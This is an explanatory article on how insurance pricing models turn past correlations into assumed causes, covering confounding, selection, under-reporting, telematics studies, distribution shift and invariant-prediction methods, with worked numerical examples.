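# Inferred causal relations in insurance models and their robustness when conditions change

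## How insurance models turn past correlations into assumed causes

Insurers set the price of a policy before they know what it will cost them. To do this, they fit statistical models to records of past policies and find correlations, such as that drivers under 25 file more claims or that customers who pay monthly leave sooner. An inferred causal relation is a correlation learned from past data that a model, or the people using it, treats as a cause. An insurer that offers a discount for a habit because customers with that habit claim less has usually made such an inference, even if no one wrote it down.

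The term "inferred causal relations" comes from insurance supervision. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS), a voluntary body with members from more than 200 jurisdictions, included a short section on these relations in its *Application Paper on the supervision of artificial intelligence* (2025) and asked insurers to document them for certain high-risk uses. One concern is fairness. Another is that a correlation can be useful to an insurer for years and then fail when the market, the customers or the insurer's own offers change.

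### What insurers predict and how the models learn it

Pricing models in motor and home insurance usually split the cost of a policy in two. Claim frequency is the number of claims per year of cover, and claim severity is the average cost of a claim. Henckaerts, Côté and colleagues (2019), in *Boosting insights in insurance tariff plans with tree-based machine learning methods*, combine them like this:

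pure premium = E(L / e) = E(N / e) × E(L / N | N > 0)

Here N is the number of claims a policyholder reports, L is their total cost, e is the length of cover in years and E stands for the expected value. The second step assumes frequency and severity are independent. The result, the pure premium, is the expected claims cost per policy before expenses and profit. A rating factor is any characteristic of the customer or the insured object that the insurer uses to set the premium, such as the driver's age or the car's power.

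Insurers also use models for more than predicting claims costs. An expert group convened by the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) listed many uses of AI in *Artificial Intelligence Governance Principles* (2021), including scoring claims for fraud, estimating how likely customers are to leave and how strongly they react to price, and coaching policyholders on exercise or driving.

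The industry's standard tool is the generalised linear model, or GLM. For claim frequency it usually has this form:

ln(expected claims) = ln(e) + β₀ + β₁z₁ + … + β_q z_q

Each z is 1 if the policyholder belongs to some category (under 25, living in a city) and 0 otherwise. Actuaries fit the model by choosing the β values that make the recorded claim counts most probable, typically under a Poisson distribution, which suits counts. Since the formula works on logarithms, each β becomes a multiplier in the tariff, so a β of 0.47 for young drivers multiplies their expected frequency by 1.6. For severity, actuaries typically use a distribution with a long tail of expensive claims, such as the gamma, and include only policies with at least one claim.

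A boosted-tree model builds its predictions in small steps. It starts with the same predicted claim frequency for everybody. The algorithm then calculates the prediction error for each policy and fits a small decision tree to those errors. The tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions (younger than 26? car older than ten years?) that sorts policies into groups with similar errors. The algorithm adds a small fraction of each group's correction to the prediction, 1% in the study by Henckaerts and colleagues, and repeats the process on the remaining errors. The final model is the sum of all these trees. On the 1997 records of 163,212 Belgian motor policyholders, the boosted trees outperformed a carefully built GLM.

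Much of the difference between the two is in their flexibility. *Model Transparency and Interpretability* (2022) explains that when a GLM takes age as a plain number, its predicted claim frequency can either rise with age or fall with age, but not both. Actuaries therefore usually group ages into bands first. In an example from *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* (2026), a GLM fitted to French motor data with age as a plain number underestimated the claim frequency of the youngest drivers and overestimated it for ages 28 to 42.

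But both methods reduce the difference between predicted and recorded claims, and neither distinguishes factors that cause claims from factors that are only correlated with them.

### Who will claim, what a change would do, what would have happened

A hypothetical motor insurer finds in its records that drivers who have taken an advanced driving course file 5 claims per 100 policy years, while other drivers file 8. With an average claim of €3,000, the pure premium is €150 for the first group and €240 for the second.

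If the insurer only wants to predict who will claim, the correlation is enough. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) describes the traditional pricing benchmark as a premium equal to expected losses. The expected loss is €150 whether the course improves people's driving or careful people happen to like courses. Premiums will cover claims as long as the same sort of people keep taking the course for similar reasons. But no book of policies is perfectly stable, because prices affect which customers stay. Henckaerts and colleagues point out that lower-risk customers tend to leave an insurer whose prices don't reflect their lower risk.

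Now the marketing department advertises the €90 difference as a discount for anyone who takes the course. The insurer is now relying on a different quantity, which is how claims change when someone takes the course who otherwise wouldn't have. This is the causal effect of the course, meaning the change in an outcome that would follow from intervening on one factor and letting everything else respond as it normally would. Say the effect on these drivers is small, from 8 claims per 100 policy years down to 7.5, and 6,000 of them sign up. Each of them now costs €225 a year in expected claims and pays €150 towards it. The insurer loses €450,000 a year on these drivers, even though the correlation in its past data was real.

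Prevention advice and renewal prices also depend on causal effects. Recommending a course is of little use if it changes nothing. An insurer may know that customers whose premiums rose left more often without knowing how many will leave *because of* the next rise.

Working out what would have happened otherwise is harder still. Marta skipped the course and reversed into a parked car in March, but she might have done so even if she had taken it. *Loss of earning capacity in Denmark* (2025), an actuarial paper on disability cover, uses the standard notation: Y⁽¹⁾ is the outcome if a person receives some measure and Y⁽⁰⁾ the outcome if they don't. Marta's file contains her Y⁽⁰⁾, and nobody will ever observe her Y⁽¹⁾. Even someone who knew the average effect exactly couldn't tell whether her claim was among the one in sixteen that the course would, on balance, have prevented. An insurer has the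 same problem when it wants to credit a coaching programme with preventing a particular loss.

An insurer's ability to learn about interventions depends heavily on how its data came about. Claims files are observational data, meaning they record events without anyone having assigned the factor under study at random. To get experimental data, the insurer would offer a free course to a randomly chosen half of its drivers and compare the claims of the two halves. Because only chance would decide who got the offer, the offer would have caused any difference in claims beyond random noise.

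*A fine-grained look at causal effects in causal spaces* (2025) illustrates the difference between observed and imposed choices with a traveller who can pay 30 Swiss francs for insurance or risk an accident bill of 1,000. It uses one table for travellers who choose for themselves and separate tables for those whose choice is made by someone else. In the example, a traveller barred from buying insurance pays nothing with probability 0.985 and 1,000 francs with probability 0.015, and takes slightly less dangerous trips than travellers who choose freely. A record of free choices wouldn't reveal that reaction without further assumptions.

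*Loss of earning capacity in Denmark* mentions insurers that decide who receives an intervention based on data they already hold and on outside chance, such as the number of claims that arrived in the past month. Because chance partly determines who receives the intervention, as in an experiment, these insurers may be able to draw causal conclusions without a planned trial.

### Where the causal claim comes in

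The IAIS paper defines inferred causality in paragraph 84. Model training, for AI and older models alike, "involves using historically identified correlations to infer causality", but inferences "are not facts", because history is only one input to insurability. The IAIS adds that AI makes it harder for people even to identify the correlations, because the data are larger and more varied and the algorithms more complex. Footnote 18 describes causal models as a specialised subset of models designed to infer causation from data. Footnote 19 gives the example of ice cream sales and shark attacks, which rise together because warm weather (a confounder) raises both.

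The draft said that model "calibration" uses correlations to infer causality. The Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, objected in a comment collected in the IAIS's *Resolution of public consultation comments on draft Application Paper* (2025). It wrote that calibration aligns predicted probabilities with observed rates and doesn't learn any relations. Training doesn't infer causality either, unless the model being trained is explicitly causal. The IAIS changed "calibration" to "training" and added causal models as a separate class, but kept the claim that training in general infers causality.

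The Geneva Association seems to be right on the narrow point. The GLM and the boosted trees contain no statement about what would happen if somebody changed a factor. *Customer Price Sensitivities in Competitive Automobile Insurance Markets* (2021), by contrast, estimates the effect of an intervention, namely how Dutch motor customers respond to changes in their renewal price. The study uses XGBoost, a popular boosted-tree program, to model each customer's propensity score, which is the probability of receiving a particular price change given the customer's characteristics. It uses the score mainly to balance the risk factors between customers with different price changes, so that their responses can be compared. Other insurers use XGBoost to predict claims. The Dutch model is causal because the study specifies an intervention and adopts a framework with assumptions that a critic can attack.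 A relation implied by an ordinary predictive model comes without such assumptions, which makes it much harder to dispute.

People therefore supply the causal claim, often early in the modelling. An actuary who accepts engine power as a rating factor but would reject star signs has some idea of what causes road accidents. In a GLM, people make this judgement one factor at a time. Boosted trees select variables automatically, so more of the judgement falls to whoever draws up the list of candidate variables.

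Explanations of how a model sets premiums can also lead people to treat correlations as causes. The IAIS offers insurers a sample text telling a customer that driving history had a 40% impact on the premium. This may describe the calculation accurately, and it even includes a real causal relation, since a different entry in the file would produce a different premium. But a customer or an underwriter can easily take it as an explanation of why accidents happen. In its comment on the draft, the US National Association of Insurance Commissioners recommended that insurers give a "rational explanation" for rating variables, meaning a plausible story that connects the variable to the risk of loss and doesn't require strict proof of causality. It is reasonable to ask for such a story, but it also encourages people to assume that the correlation is causal.

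In the driving-course example, the model correctly predicted who would claim, and the insurer's only mistake was to act on that prediction by offering the discount. The IAIS sentence describes what organisations do with models better than it describes what happens in training. Read that way, the concern it raises still holds despite the objection.

### Robustness and the kinds of shift

An insurer that uses a factor only for pricing does not need to claim that the factor causes losses, but it still has to assume that the correlation will last.

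Robustness is a model's ability to keep performing acceptably when data or conditions differ from those it was trained on. The IAIS named robustness as one of the five topics of its paper when it published the final version on 2 July 2025. The paper lists tests for robustness, from stress tests to rare cases, but doesn't formally define it. EIOPA's expert group asks for outcomes that are stable over time, which is close to robustness but not the same, because a model whose outputs stay steady while repair costs double is useless. Good results on held-out data don't establish robustness either. Henckaerts and colleagues split their Belgian portfolio into six parts with deliberately similar claims and tested on each part in turn. All six parts come from one insurer in one year, so the better results for boosted trees are evidence about prediction under unchanged conditions.

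A distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. Côté and Côté (2026), in *Quantifying structural stability of transparent models for general insurance pricing*, note that these shifts happen quickly in general insurance because contracts are short, so insurers need to update their models regularly.

In a covariate shift, the mix of customers or other inputs, P(X), changes, but the probability of each outcome Y for given inputs X, P(Y | X), stays the same. For example, an insurer might join a price-comparison site and attract many more young city drivers, while 22-year-olds in the city still file claims at the same rate. In a concept shift, P(Y | X) changes, as when garages raise their rates and the same dent in the same car costs 30% more to repair. Both shifts can happen at once.

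The terminology is inconsistent. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) criticizes researchers for using "concept drift" and "data drift" interchangeably. Machine-learning papers often call covariate shift "virtual drift" and concept shift "real drift", a distinction that Brauer, Menzel and Wüthrich (2025) carry over to non-life insurance pricing in *Model Monitoring*. The IAIS uses "concept drift" for any change in the underlying data distribution.

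The distinction matters because the remedies differ. According to *What Changed?* (2026), a concept shift calls for retraining, whereas a covariate shift calls for reweighting the old data or collecting more, and retraining after a covariate shift can make the predictions less well calibrated. Detectors that monitor only the inputs also miss every pure concept shift. The IAIS suggests automated alerts for significant changes in the data distribution, but if those alerts track only the customer mix, a 30% rise in the garages' rates won't trigger them.

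Covariate shift can still cause mispricing. The French GLM matched total claims in its training data because its errors for different drivers cancelled out. If the share of the youngest drivers doubled, the errors would probably stop cancelling, and an insurer pricing with that model would collect too little even though no driver's risk had changed.

The insurer's own driving-course discount causes a concept shift. Suppose 2,000 drivers, with 5 claims per 100 policy years, had taken the course before the campaign, and 6,000 drivers, with 7.5, took it because of the campaign. The claim frequency among drivers with the course rises from 5 to (2,000 × 5 + 6,000 × 7.5) / 8,000, or about 6.9, even though no one's driving has got worse. Retraining on the new records would correct the price for this group, but the insurer would still have to guess the effect of its next discount because the new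 records are observational too.

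## How a factor can predict claims without causing them

Most of the gap between drivers with and without the advanced course arose because careful people tend to take such courses. When a factor predicts claims without causing them, the usual reasons are confounding, reverse causation, selection and measurement. Causal diagrams make the differences between these easier to see. In these diagrams, an arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first would change the second.

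### Four ways to get a misleading correlation

A confounder is a variable that influences both the factor and the outcome. City traffic is an example when the factor is harsh braking, which insurers can record through telematics (a device or phone app that logs how someone drives):

harsh braking ← city traffic → claims

People in dense traffic brake hard more often and also have more cars around them to hit. Harsh braking would therefore predict claims even if it never caused an accident, and a driver who learned to brake gently would still face the same traffic. *Can Telematics Improve Driving Style?* (Cevolini, Morotti and colleagues, 2023) describes driving behaviour as causally related to accidents, and age and gender as proxies. Phone use at the wheel plausibly does cause accidents, but the driving score in the paper's data also counts time spent on urban roads and at night, so part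 of any correlation between such a score and claims would reflect where and when people have to drive.

In reverse causation, the outcome influences the factor. Suppose a home insurer's file records whether each house has a cellar pump, but not when the owner bought it. Many owners buy one after a flood:

flood claim → cellar pump

The file will show more flood claims among houses with pumps, and a model trained on it may charge more for a pump that actually reduces damage. Drivers' expectations can also create a misleading correlation. Sloan, Robinson and Eldred, in *Does Private Information Influence Automobile Insurance Purchase Decisions?*, found that drivers who thought an accident more likely bought insurance that left them less exposed to liability and also had accidents more often. An insurer that knew only the correlation between generous cover and accidents might conclude that cover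 makes people careless. An accident next year can't cause a purchase this year, so one could also treat the driver's private knowledge of the risk as a confounder.

Selection concerns which customers get into the data at all, since an insurer only observes claims from applicants it accepted. Imagine that half of all houses are well kept and have 2 claims per 100 a year, while the other half are badly kept and have 10, whatever their roof. The insurer accepts every house with a pitched roof, but accepts a flat roof only if a surveyor finds the house well kept:

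flat roof → acceptance ← upkeep → claims

Suppose an insurer accepts flat-roofed houses only if a survey finds good upkeep. Among its customers, flat-roofed houses have 2 claims per 100 and other houses have 6. Roof type and upkeep are unrelated among houses in general, but because of the insurer's selection, every flat-roofed house it accepts is well kept. A model that includes roof type but not upkeep will therefore treat a flat roof as a sign of low risk. If the insurer then drops the survey because flat-roofed houses look safe, their claim frequency triples. Economists also use the word "selection" when customers choose a product, as when careful drivers sign up for telematics. In a causal diagram, this is confounding, because carefulness influences both the choice and the claims.

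Claim counts understate accidents because not every accident leads to a claim. In a bonus-malus system, the premium falls after a claim-free year and rises after a claim, so drivers may prefer to pay for small repairs themselves. Lemaire, in *La soif du bonus*, called this the "hunger for bonus" and calculated which losses a driver is better off not reporting.

accidents → reported claims ← cost of reporting

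*Better Safe than Sorry?* (Abbring, Chiappori and Zavadil, 2008) describes a Dutch scheme in which a driver in class 8 pays 45% of the base premium next year after no claim and 80% after one claim. If the base premium is €1,000, reporting a scratch costs the driver €350 next year alone, so it makes sense to pay for a €300 repair instead. *Optimal Claiming Strategies in Bonus Malus Systems and Implied Markov Chains* (2017) adds that insurers themselves suggest this calculation to customers who are about to report a small loss, as happened to one of its authors. In the Dutch data, customers withdrew 2,463 of 34,491 at-fault claims, about 7%, and so avoided a higher premium. The data don't include losses that customers never reported.

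An insurer pays for reported claims, not accidents, so it can reasonably base its prices on claims. It goes wrong if it takes few claims as proof of safe driving, or if it changes the cost of reporting and expects claims to stay the same. *Optimal Underreporting and Competitive Equilibrium* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in a market with two insurers, the loss below which a rational customer doesn't report it depends continuously on the premiums in the bonus-malus scale. A new scale can therefore change the claim frequency even if the number of accidents stays the same. *Number of Accidents or Number of Claims?* (Boucher, Denuit and Guillen, 2009) tries to estimate accidents from claims by assuming that accidents follow a Poisson distribution and that drivers report only some of them. The estimate depends on these assumptions, which the insurer's data can't confirm.

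### A telematics discount that loses money

A hypothetical motor insurer has 10,000 customers. Half are careful drivers with a 5% chance of a claim each year, and the other half have a 15% chance. The insurer offers a telematics device that, in this example, has no effect on anyone's driving. 60% of the careful drivers choose it and only 20% of the others do, perhaps because careful drivers expect a good score.

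| | With device | Claims | Without device | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful drivers | 3,000 | 150 (5%) | 2,000 | 100 (5%) |
| Other drivers | 1,000 | 150 (15%) | 4,000 | 600 (15%) |
| All drivers | 4,000 | 300 (7.5%) | 6,000 | 700 (11.7%) |

The insurer has no record of who is careful, so it can fit its model only to the bottom row. At €4,000 per claim, the pure premium is €300 for drivers with the device and about €467 for those without. The insurer then tests the model on a random quarter of the policies, which it kept out of the training data. The model predicts 75 claims among the 1,000 held-out drivers with a device, and the actual number matches apart from random noise. The test is sound, but it can't show what would happen if drivers had no choice about the device, because the held-out drivers chose whether to have one just as everyone else did.

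Because of this result, the insurer fits the device to every car and charges everyone €300. Claim frequency among drivers with the device is now 10%, a third above the prediction, and claims cost an average of €400 per driver. The insurer collects €3 million and pays out €4 million. It also paid out €4 million before, since nobody's driving has changed, but drivers without a device were then paying €467 each, which covered the difference.

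As with the driving-course discount, this is a concept shift for a model that includes only the device. If the model had also included carefulness, only the mix of drivers would have changed.

### Comparing like with like

The top two rows of the table show that the device does nothing. Careful drivers have a 5% claim frequency with or without it, and the others have 15% with or without it. To get one figure for the whole portfolio, the insurer can calculate the difference within each group and average the results, weighting each group by its share of all drivers:

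average effect = Σₓ P(X = x) × (E[Y | D = 1, X = x] − E[Y | D = 0, X = x])

In this adjustment formula, Y is the number of claims, D is 1 for drivers with the device and 0 for the rest, and X is the confounder, here carefulness. The result is 0.5 × (5% − 5%) + 0.5 × (15% − 15%) = 0. The same weights give the right forecast for fitting the device to everyone, 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 15% = 10%. The insurer wrongly forecast 7.5% because it used the weights for drivers who chose the device, 75% of whom were careful, compared with 50% of all drivers.

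*An introduction to flexible methods for policy evaluation* (Huber, 2019) sets out the assumptions behind the formula. The most demanding is that there is no unmeasured confounder. Among customers with the same X, who has the device must be as good as random. In symbols, Y⁽¹⁾ and Y⁽⁰⁾ must be independent of D given X.

Every group must also contain some drivers with the device and some without, a condition called overlap. The example meets this condition because the probability of having the device is 0.6 for careful drivers and 0.2 for the others. If every careful driver had the device, the insurer would have no data on careful drivers without it. The home insurer has this problem with badly kept flat-roofed houses because it has never accepted any.

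Finally, the intervention has to be well defined. Having the device could mean choosing it in return for a discount or getting it without being asked or rewarded, and people may drive differently in the two cases. Huber also assumes that each person's outcome depends only on their own treatment. That assumption would fail if monitored drivers became calmer and this reduced their neighbours' accidents.

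If the insurer never recorded carefulness, it can't use the formula, and no other calculation with the same two columns will replace it. It might have a proxy, such as a clean licence, which 80% of careful drivers and 20% of the others have. If the licence has no other connection with the device or with claims, adjusting for it reduces the gap between drivers with and without the device from 4.2 percentage points to 2.9. The forecast for fitting the device to everyone rises from 7.5% to 8.2%, and the premium from €300 to €330, which is still €70 too low. A better proxy would bring the premium closer to the correct one, but the insurer can't tell from its file how close it is. It can run a sensitivity analysis, which calculates how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain the remaining gap, or it can run a trial that offers the device at random.

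### Why more data does not cure the error

It is tempting to think that a larger file would eventually reveal the truth. Huber gives a formula for the bias, which is the raw difference between the two groups minus the causal effect:

bias = (E[Y | D = 1] − E[Y⁽¹⁾]) + (E[Y⁽⁰⁾] − E[Y | D = 0])

In the example this is (7.5 − 10) + (10 − 11.7), or about −4.2 percentage points. The formula doesn't include the number of drivers. A larger sample reduces only the random noise, which makes the insurer more certain of the wrong answer. With 10,000 drivers, the 95% confidence interval for the raw difference extends about 1.2 points either side of −4.2, and with a million it extends about 0.1 points.

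Guarantees about prediction errors have a similar limit. In *From Explaining to Enabling*, Fernandes Machado and Huang (2026) develop a method for telling policyholders which changes would lower their premium, filtering out suggestions where the model is too uncertain. They warn against reading the suggestions as causal claims, since they reflect statistical association. Their bound on the error rate also assumes that policyholders' profiles after the changes come from the same population as the calibration data. Drivers who fit a device because their insurer recommended it probably come from a different population than drivers who wanted one anyway.

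More columns can help where more rows can't, provided one of them records the confounder. Even then, the insurer needs to know something that isn't in the table. Suppose it now has a column for carefulness and can fill in every cell. Two diagrams fit the numbers:

device ← carefulness → claims

device → carefulness → claims

In the first diagram, careful people choose the device. In the second, the device makes people careful, so that 75% of drivers with it are careful compared with 33% of those without. Both diagrams reproduce the table exactly, but they predict different claim frequencies if everyone is given the device: 10% under the first and 7.5% under the second. If the second is right, €300 is the correct premium after all. Adjusting for carefulness gives the right answer under the first diagram but hides a real effect under the second. This is why Huber requires that the treatment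 doesn't affect the control variables, which in practice means measuring them before the treatment starts. A record showing that these drivers were already careful before they got the device would show that the first diagram is the right one.

The table rules out some diagrams. For example, if there were a direct arrow from the device to claims, careful drivers with the device would normally have a different claim rate from careful drivers without it, but the rates are the same. Several diagrams often remain, and choosing between them requires knowledge of how the data arose.

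The same difficulty arises in testing whether insurance makes people careless, because risky drivers also tend to buy more cover. Researchers who had only a snapshot of contracts and claims found it hard to separate the two effects, so Abbring and colleagues used changes over time. Under the Dutch scheme, each claim changes how much the next one will cost the driver, so if drivers respond to incentives, the same person's claim rate should change too. The researchers found that drivers claimed less when a claim would cost them more. The data contain only claims, so it is harder to tell whether these drivers had fewer accidents or just reported fewer. With some further assumptions, the researchers conclude that at least part of the response was in reporting.

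### Selection in real telematics programmes

Modellers who use telematics data know that the drivers in it may be unusual. *Cost-sensitive Multi-class AdaBoost for Understanding Driving Behavior with Telematics* (2020), which uses data from a Canadian insurer, mentions a "perceived self-selection" among them. Comparing drivers with and without a device is not enough to measure how much of the telematics drivers' better claims record is due to selection.

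The most informative study is *Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2021), which uses data on more than a million drivers at a large US insurer, covering 22 states from 2012 to 2016. New customers could plug a monitoring device into their car for up to six months in return for possible discounts later. Because the monitoring was temporary, Jin and Vasserman could compare each monitored driver's claims during and after it. They then subtracted the change among unmonitored drivers over the same periods. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any fixed difference between the two groups, including in carefulness.

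Monitored drivers had 0.009 fewer claims per six-month period while the device was in the car than they had afterwards, a reduction of 23%. Drivers used the device for only 142 days on average, and Jin and Vasserman estimate that monitoring for the full period would reduce claims by 29.5%. In the first period, monitored drivers had 0.014 fewer claims than unmonitored drivers, after allowing for the characteristics the insurer used in pricing. So the change in behaviour explains 64% of the gap and selection explains the rest. An insurer that attributed the whole gap to the device would have overstated its effect by more than half. Selection was also visible in the period after the device came out, when drivers who had completed the programme were still 22% safer than unmonitored drivers.

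These estimates depend on claims in the two groups otherwise moving in parallel. The customers were new, so Jin and Vasserman could not check this against an earlier period, though they found no divergence between the groups after monitoring ended. Some drivers may also have learned lasting good habits, which would make selection look larger than it was, but a test based on earlier speeding violations showed no clear sign of this. Under-reporting is less of a concern than usual because the study counts only liability claims, which involve another party, whereas drivers can largely choose whether to report a single-car accident.

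An insurer can't use even the 64% to predict what would happen if it monitored everybody, because only about 10 to 20% of customers completed the programme. Jin and Vasserman point out that people who declined may be less able to change how they drive, so the effect on the volunteers is probably larger than it would be on the average customer. They don't extend their results to programmes with far higher participation. The invented insurer lost €1 million by making that extension.

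Drivers who leave a programme early can also distort the results. In Jin and Vasserman's data, 27% of those who started monitoring didn't finish, and nearly all of them left during a grace period in which the insurer told them what discount to expect. Cevolini and colleagues review another US study, by Soleymanian, Weinberg and Zhu, which followed more than 100,000 customers of one insurer over 32 months. The average driving score rose about 9%, from 62.05 in the first week to 67.87 in week 26. But 15% of the monitored customers left in weeks 11 and 12, and harsh braking then declined significantly. Cevolini and colleagues interpret this decline as self-selection, with the worse drivers leaving and the better ones staying.

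The earlier trials in their review had mixed results. Wouters and Bos fitted recorders to some vehicles in company fleets, compared them with a control group over 12 months and found 20% fewer accidents overall, though the reduction was statistically significant in only some fleets. Farmer, Kirley and McCartt monitored 85 newly licensed teenagers near Washington, DC, for 24 weeks and reported their driving to the parents on a website. They found no significant change, and the parents rarely looked at the website. Bolderdijk and colleagues paid about 150 young drivers to keep to the speed limit. Speeding fell modestly while the payments lasted and rose again when they stopped, so an insurer that fits the same device without a reward shouldn't expect the same effect.

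## Whether causal relations hold better than correlations when conditions change

The telematics discount failed because the correlation behind it depended on who chose the device. Many researchers have concluded from failures like this one that a model built on causes should keep working when customers or markets change, because the causes will still have their effects. *Causal Regularization* (2019) noted a growing belief that models have to be causal to generalise across domains. This reasoning holds under certain conditions, but on real data, models restricted to likely causes have mostly predicted worse in new conditions than models that use every available variable.

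### Why causes should be more stable

An outcome comes from a mechanism, which one can write as an equation:

Y = f(direct causes of Y, noise)

The direct causes of a collision's cost might be the speed of impact, the type of car and the garage's hourly rate. A structural causal model has one equation relating each variable to its direct causes, so it would have separate equations for how fast people drive, which cars they buy and what garages charge.

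A change in conditions usually alters some of these equations and leaves the others unchanged. Joining a price-comparison site, for instance, changes which cars an insurer covers but not what a given repair costs.

If a change doesn't affect the outcome's own equation, the distribution of the outcome given its direct causes stays the same. A model that has learned this distribution can still use it, because changes elsewhere only alter the distribution of the model's inputs (covariate shift). Other correlations can change because they also depend on other equations. For example, if harsh braking predicts claims because of city traffic, a new ring road could weaken the correlation even if driving skill stays the same.

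Statisticians call a relation invariant if it stays the same across environments, meaning the years, regions, sales channels or insurers the data come from. An invariant relation doesn't guarantee a constant average error. If the new customers are inherently harder to predict, errors will grow even for a perfect causal model. A model that estimates the relation imperfectly, like the French GLM, can also misprice when the mix of customers changes.

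### A fraud example

Suppose an insurer wants to predict how much policyholders exaggerate their claims. In this invented example, exaggeration (Y) depends on motive (X), such as financial pressure, and leaves traces (Z) in the documents, such as invoices that don't match the photographs:

Y = X + e

Z = Y + u

Here e and u are independent noise terms with mean 0 and variance 1, so their typical size is one unit. The insurer knows Y for a sample of old claims that it investigated thoroughly. Motive causes exaggeration, but the traces don't, because tidying up an invoice doesn't make an exaggerated claim honest.

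The causal model predicts Y from motive alone. Its best prediction is X, with error e and a mean squared error of 1. A model that also uses the traces has two equally noisy readings of Y, since X is off by e and Z is off by u. Its best prediction is their average, (X + Z)/2, with error (e − u)/2. Although the traces cause nothing, including them halves the mean squared error to (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5.

Now forgers get better software, which shifts the traces by c units for the same exaggeration. The insurer keeps using the old model, so every prediction moves by c/2 and the mean squared error becomes 0.5 + c²/4.

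| Shift in traces (c) | Error using motive only | Error using motive and traces |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1.41 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 2.75 |

The causal model has the lower error only if the shift is larger than about 1.41 units in either direction, so whether to use it depends on how likely a large shift is. An insurer that expects either no shift or a shift of 3 units, and wants to minimize its average error, should drop the traces only if it puts the chance of the shift above 22%. An insurer that cares mainly about the worst case would drop them at a lower probability.

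It can also compromise between the two models. If it gives the traces a weight of 1/11 and motive a weight of 10/11, the error is about 0.83 before the shift and 0.91 after a shift of 3 units. Both errors are lower than the causal model's. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) mentions anchor regression, which makes this kind of compromise for linear models, between using all variables and using only the causal ones.

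The insurer could also investigate ten randomly chosen new claims and correct the old model by its average error on them. The mean squared error would then fall to about 0.55, however large the shift was. This works only if the shift is about the same for every claim and stays constant, which it wouldn't if forgers responded to each correction.

### Procedures that look for invariant relations

An insurer often doesn't know which variables are causes. In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) reason that if causal relations are stable across environments, one can look for stable relations to find causes.

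Invariant causal prediction needs data from at least two environments. It takes every set of candidate variables, including the empty set, and tests whether the outcome depends on that set in the same way in every environment. With linear models, one can fit a single regression to all the data and check whether its errors have the same mean and spread in each environment. The method discards every set that fails and reports only the variables that appear in all the remaining sets. If the test is run at the 5% level, the true set of direct causes should pass with 95% probability. When it passes, every reported variable must be a direct cause, because it also belongs to the true set.

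Suppose the fraud insurer has data from two regions. In region B, the average motive is 2 units higher than in region A, and the same exaggeration leaves traces that are 3 units stronger. If motive has a variance of 1 in both regions, the best predictions are:

| Variables used | Best prediction in region A | Best prediction in region B | Same relation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 | No |
| Motive | X | X | Yes |
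| Traces | 0.67 Z | 0.67 Z − 1.33 | No |
| Motive and traces | (X + Z)/2 | (X + Z)/2 − 1.5 | No |

With enough data, only the set containing just motive passes the test, so the method correctly identifies motive as a cause. But if average motive were the same in both regions, exaggeration would also have the same distribution in both, and the empty set would pass too. These two sets share no variable, so the method would identify no causes.

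The method is deliberately cautious, so when the environments are too similar or the samples too small, too many sets of variables pass the test and it usually reports fewer causes rather than wrong ones. An insurer can therefore complete the whole procedure and learn nothing. The number of sets to test also grows quickly, with 20 candidate variables forming more than a million. The guarantee fails if the outcome's own mechanism differs between environments, for example because garages in one region charge more. The true causes may then fail the test.

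Invariant risk minimisation, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, replaces this search with a penalty during training. The model first condenses its inputs into a few features and then predicts from those features. The aim is to find features for which the same final step is the best possible one in every environment. Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, gives the usual practical version, which in simplified notation is:

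minimise the sum over environments of Rᵉ(h) + λ × (slope of Rᵉ(w × h) at w = 1)²

Here h is the model's prediction, Rᵉ is its average error in environment e, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The number w multiplies all the predictions. If scaling them slightly up or down would reduce the error in some environment, the slope there isn't zero and the penalty is positive. In the fraud example, predicting from motive alone has no penalty in either region. Predicting from the average of motive and traces has no penalty in region A but a large one in region B.

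The method needs environments that differ enough, and Fokoué lists how many it needs as an open problem. It can also enforce the wrong kind of stability. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, point out that different causal structures call for incompatible requirements. If the inputs cause the outcome, the distribution of the outcome given the inputs should be the same in every environment, but if the outcome causes the inputs, as exaggeration causes traces, the distribution of the inputs given the outcome should be the same. Training that enforces the wrong requirement can discard the information that predicts best.

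Behnam and Wang propose using the data to choose between three such structures. They argue that a model can meet the correct requirement without losing much accuracy, but can't meet the wrong ones without a larger loss. They report good results on simulated data and image benchmarks. However, they assume that changes in the environment act only through hidden variables. This excludes direct changes to the link between inputs and outcome, which are among the most common changes in insurance.

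### Where the invariance argument fails

The mechanism that produces the outcome often changes. Garages raise their rates, and a bumper full of sensors costs more to replace than a plain one. Driver-assistance systems can change how often the same driver has an accident in the same traffic. A causal model that omits these factors has no protection against such changes, because they alter the equation it learned. In principle, the insurer could add garage rates and car technology to the list of causes, which would turn the concept shift into a covariate shift. But if the old data contain hardly any cars with the new technology, the model can't learn its effect.

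In such cases a consequence of the outcome can be more useful than its causes. Suppose that claims-management firms start coaching policyholders, and everyone exaggerates by 3 units more for the same motive. The mean squared error of the causal model rises from 1 to 10. The model that also uses traces has an error of only 2.75, because the additional exaggeration leaves additional traces. More generally, if exaggeration rises by d units, the errors are 1 + d² and 0.5 + d²/4, so the causal model has the larger error whatever the size of the change. The causal model is more robust, however, when forgers change how they leave traces.

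Unmeasured causes are a problem even if every variable in the model is a real cause. Suppose claims rise with engine power in every region, but powerful cars are more common in the countryside, where traffic is light. A model fitted to all regions without a traffic variable may estimate that engine power reduces claims. The relation between power and claims isn't invariant here, because it depends on how power and traffic are correlated in each region.

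Reddy and colleagues simulated this situation with a hidden variable that influences both an input X and the outcome Y and has a different average in each environment. Y increased with X within each environment, but a linear regression on the combined data showed Y decreasing with X. Invariant risk minimisation gave a similar result, as did two other methods designed for robustness: VREX, which penalises differences in error between environments, and Group DRO, which minimises the error in the worst environment. Adding variables that don't cause the outcome improved the regression. It recovered the correct direction with summary figures for each environment, such as the mean of X, and predicted better still with a proxy for the hidden variable.

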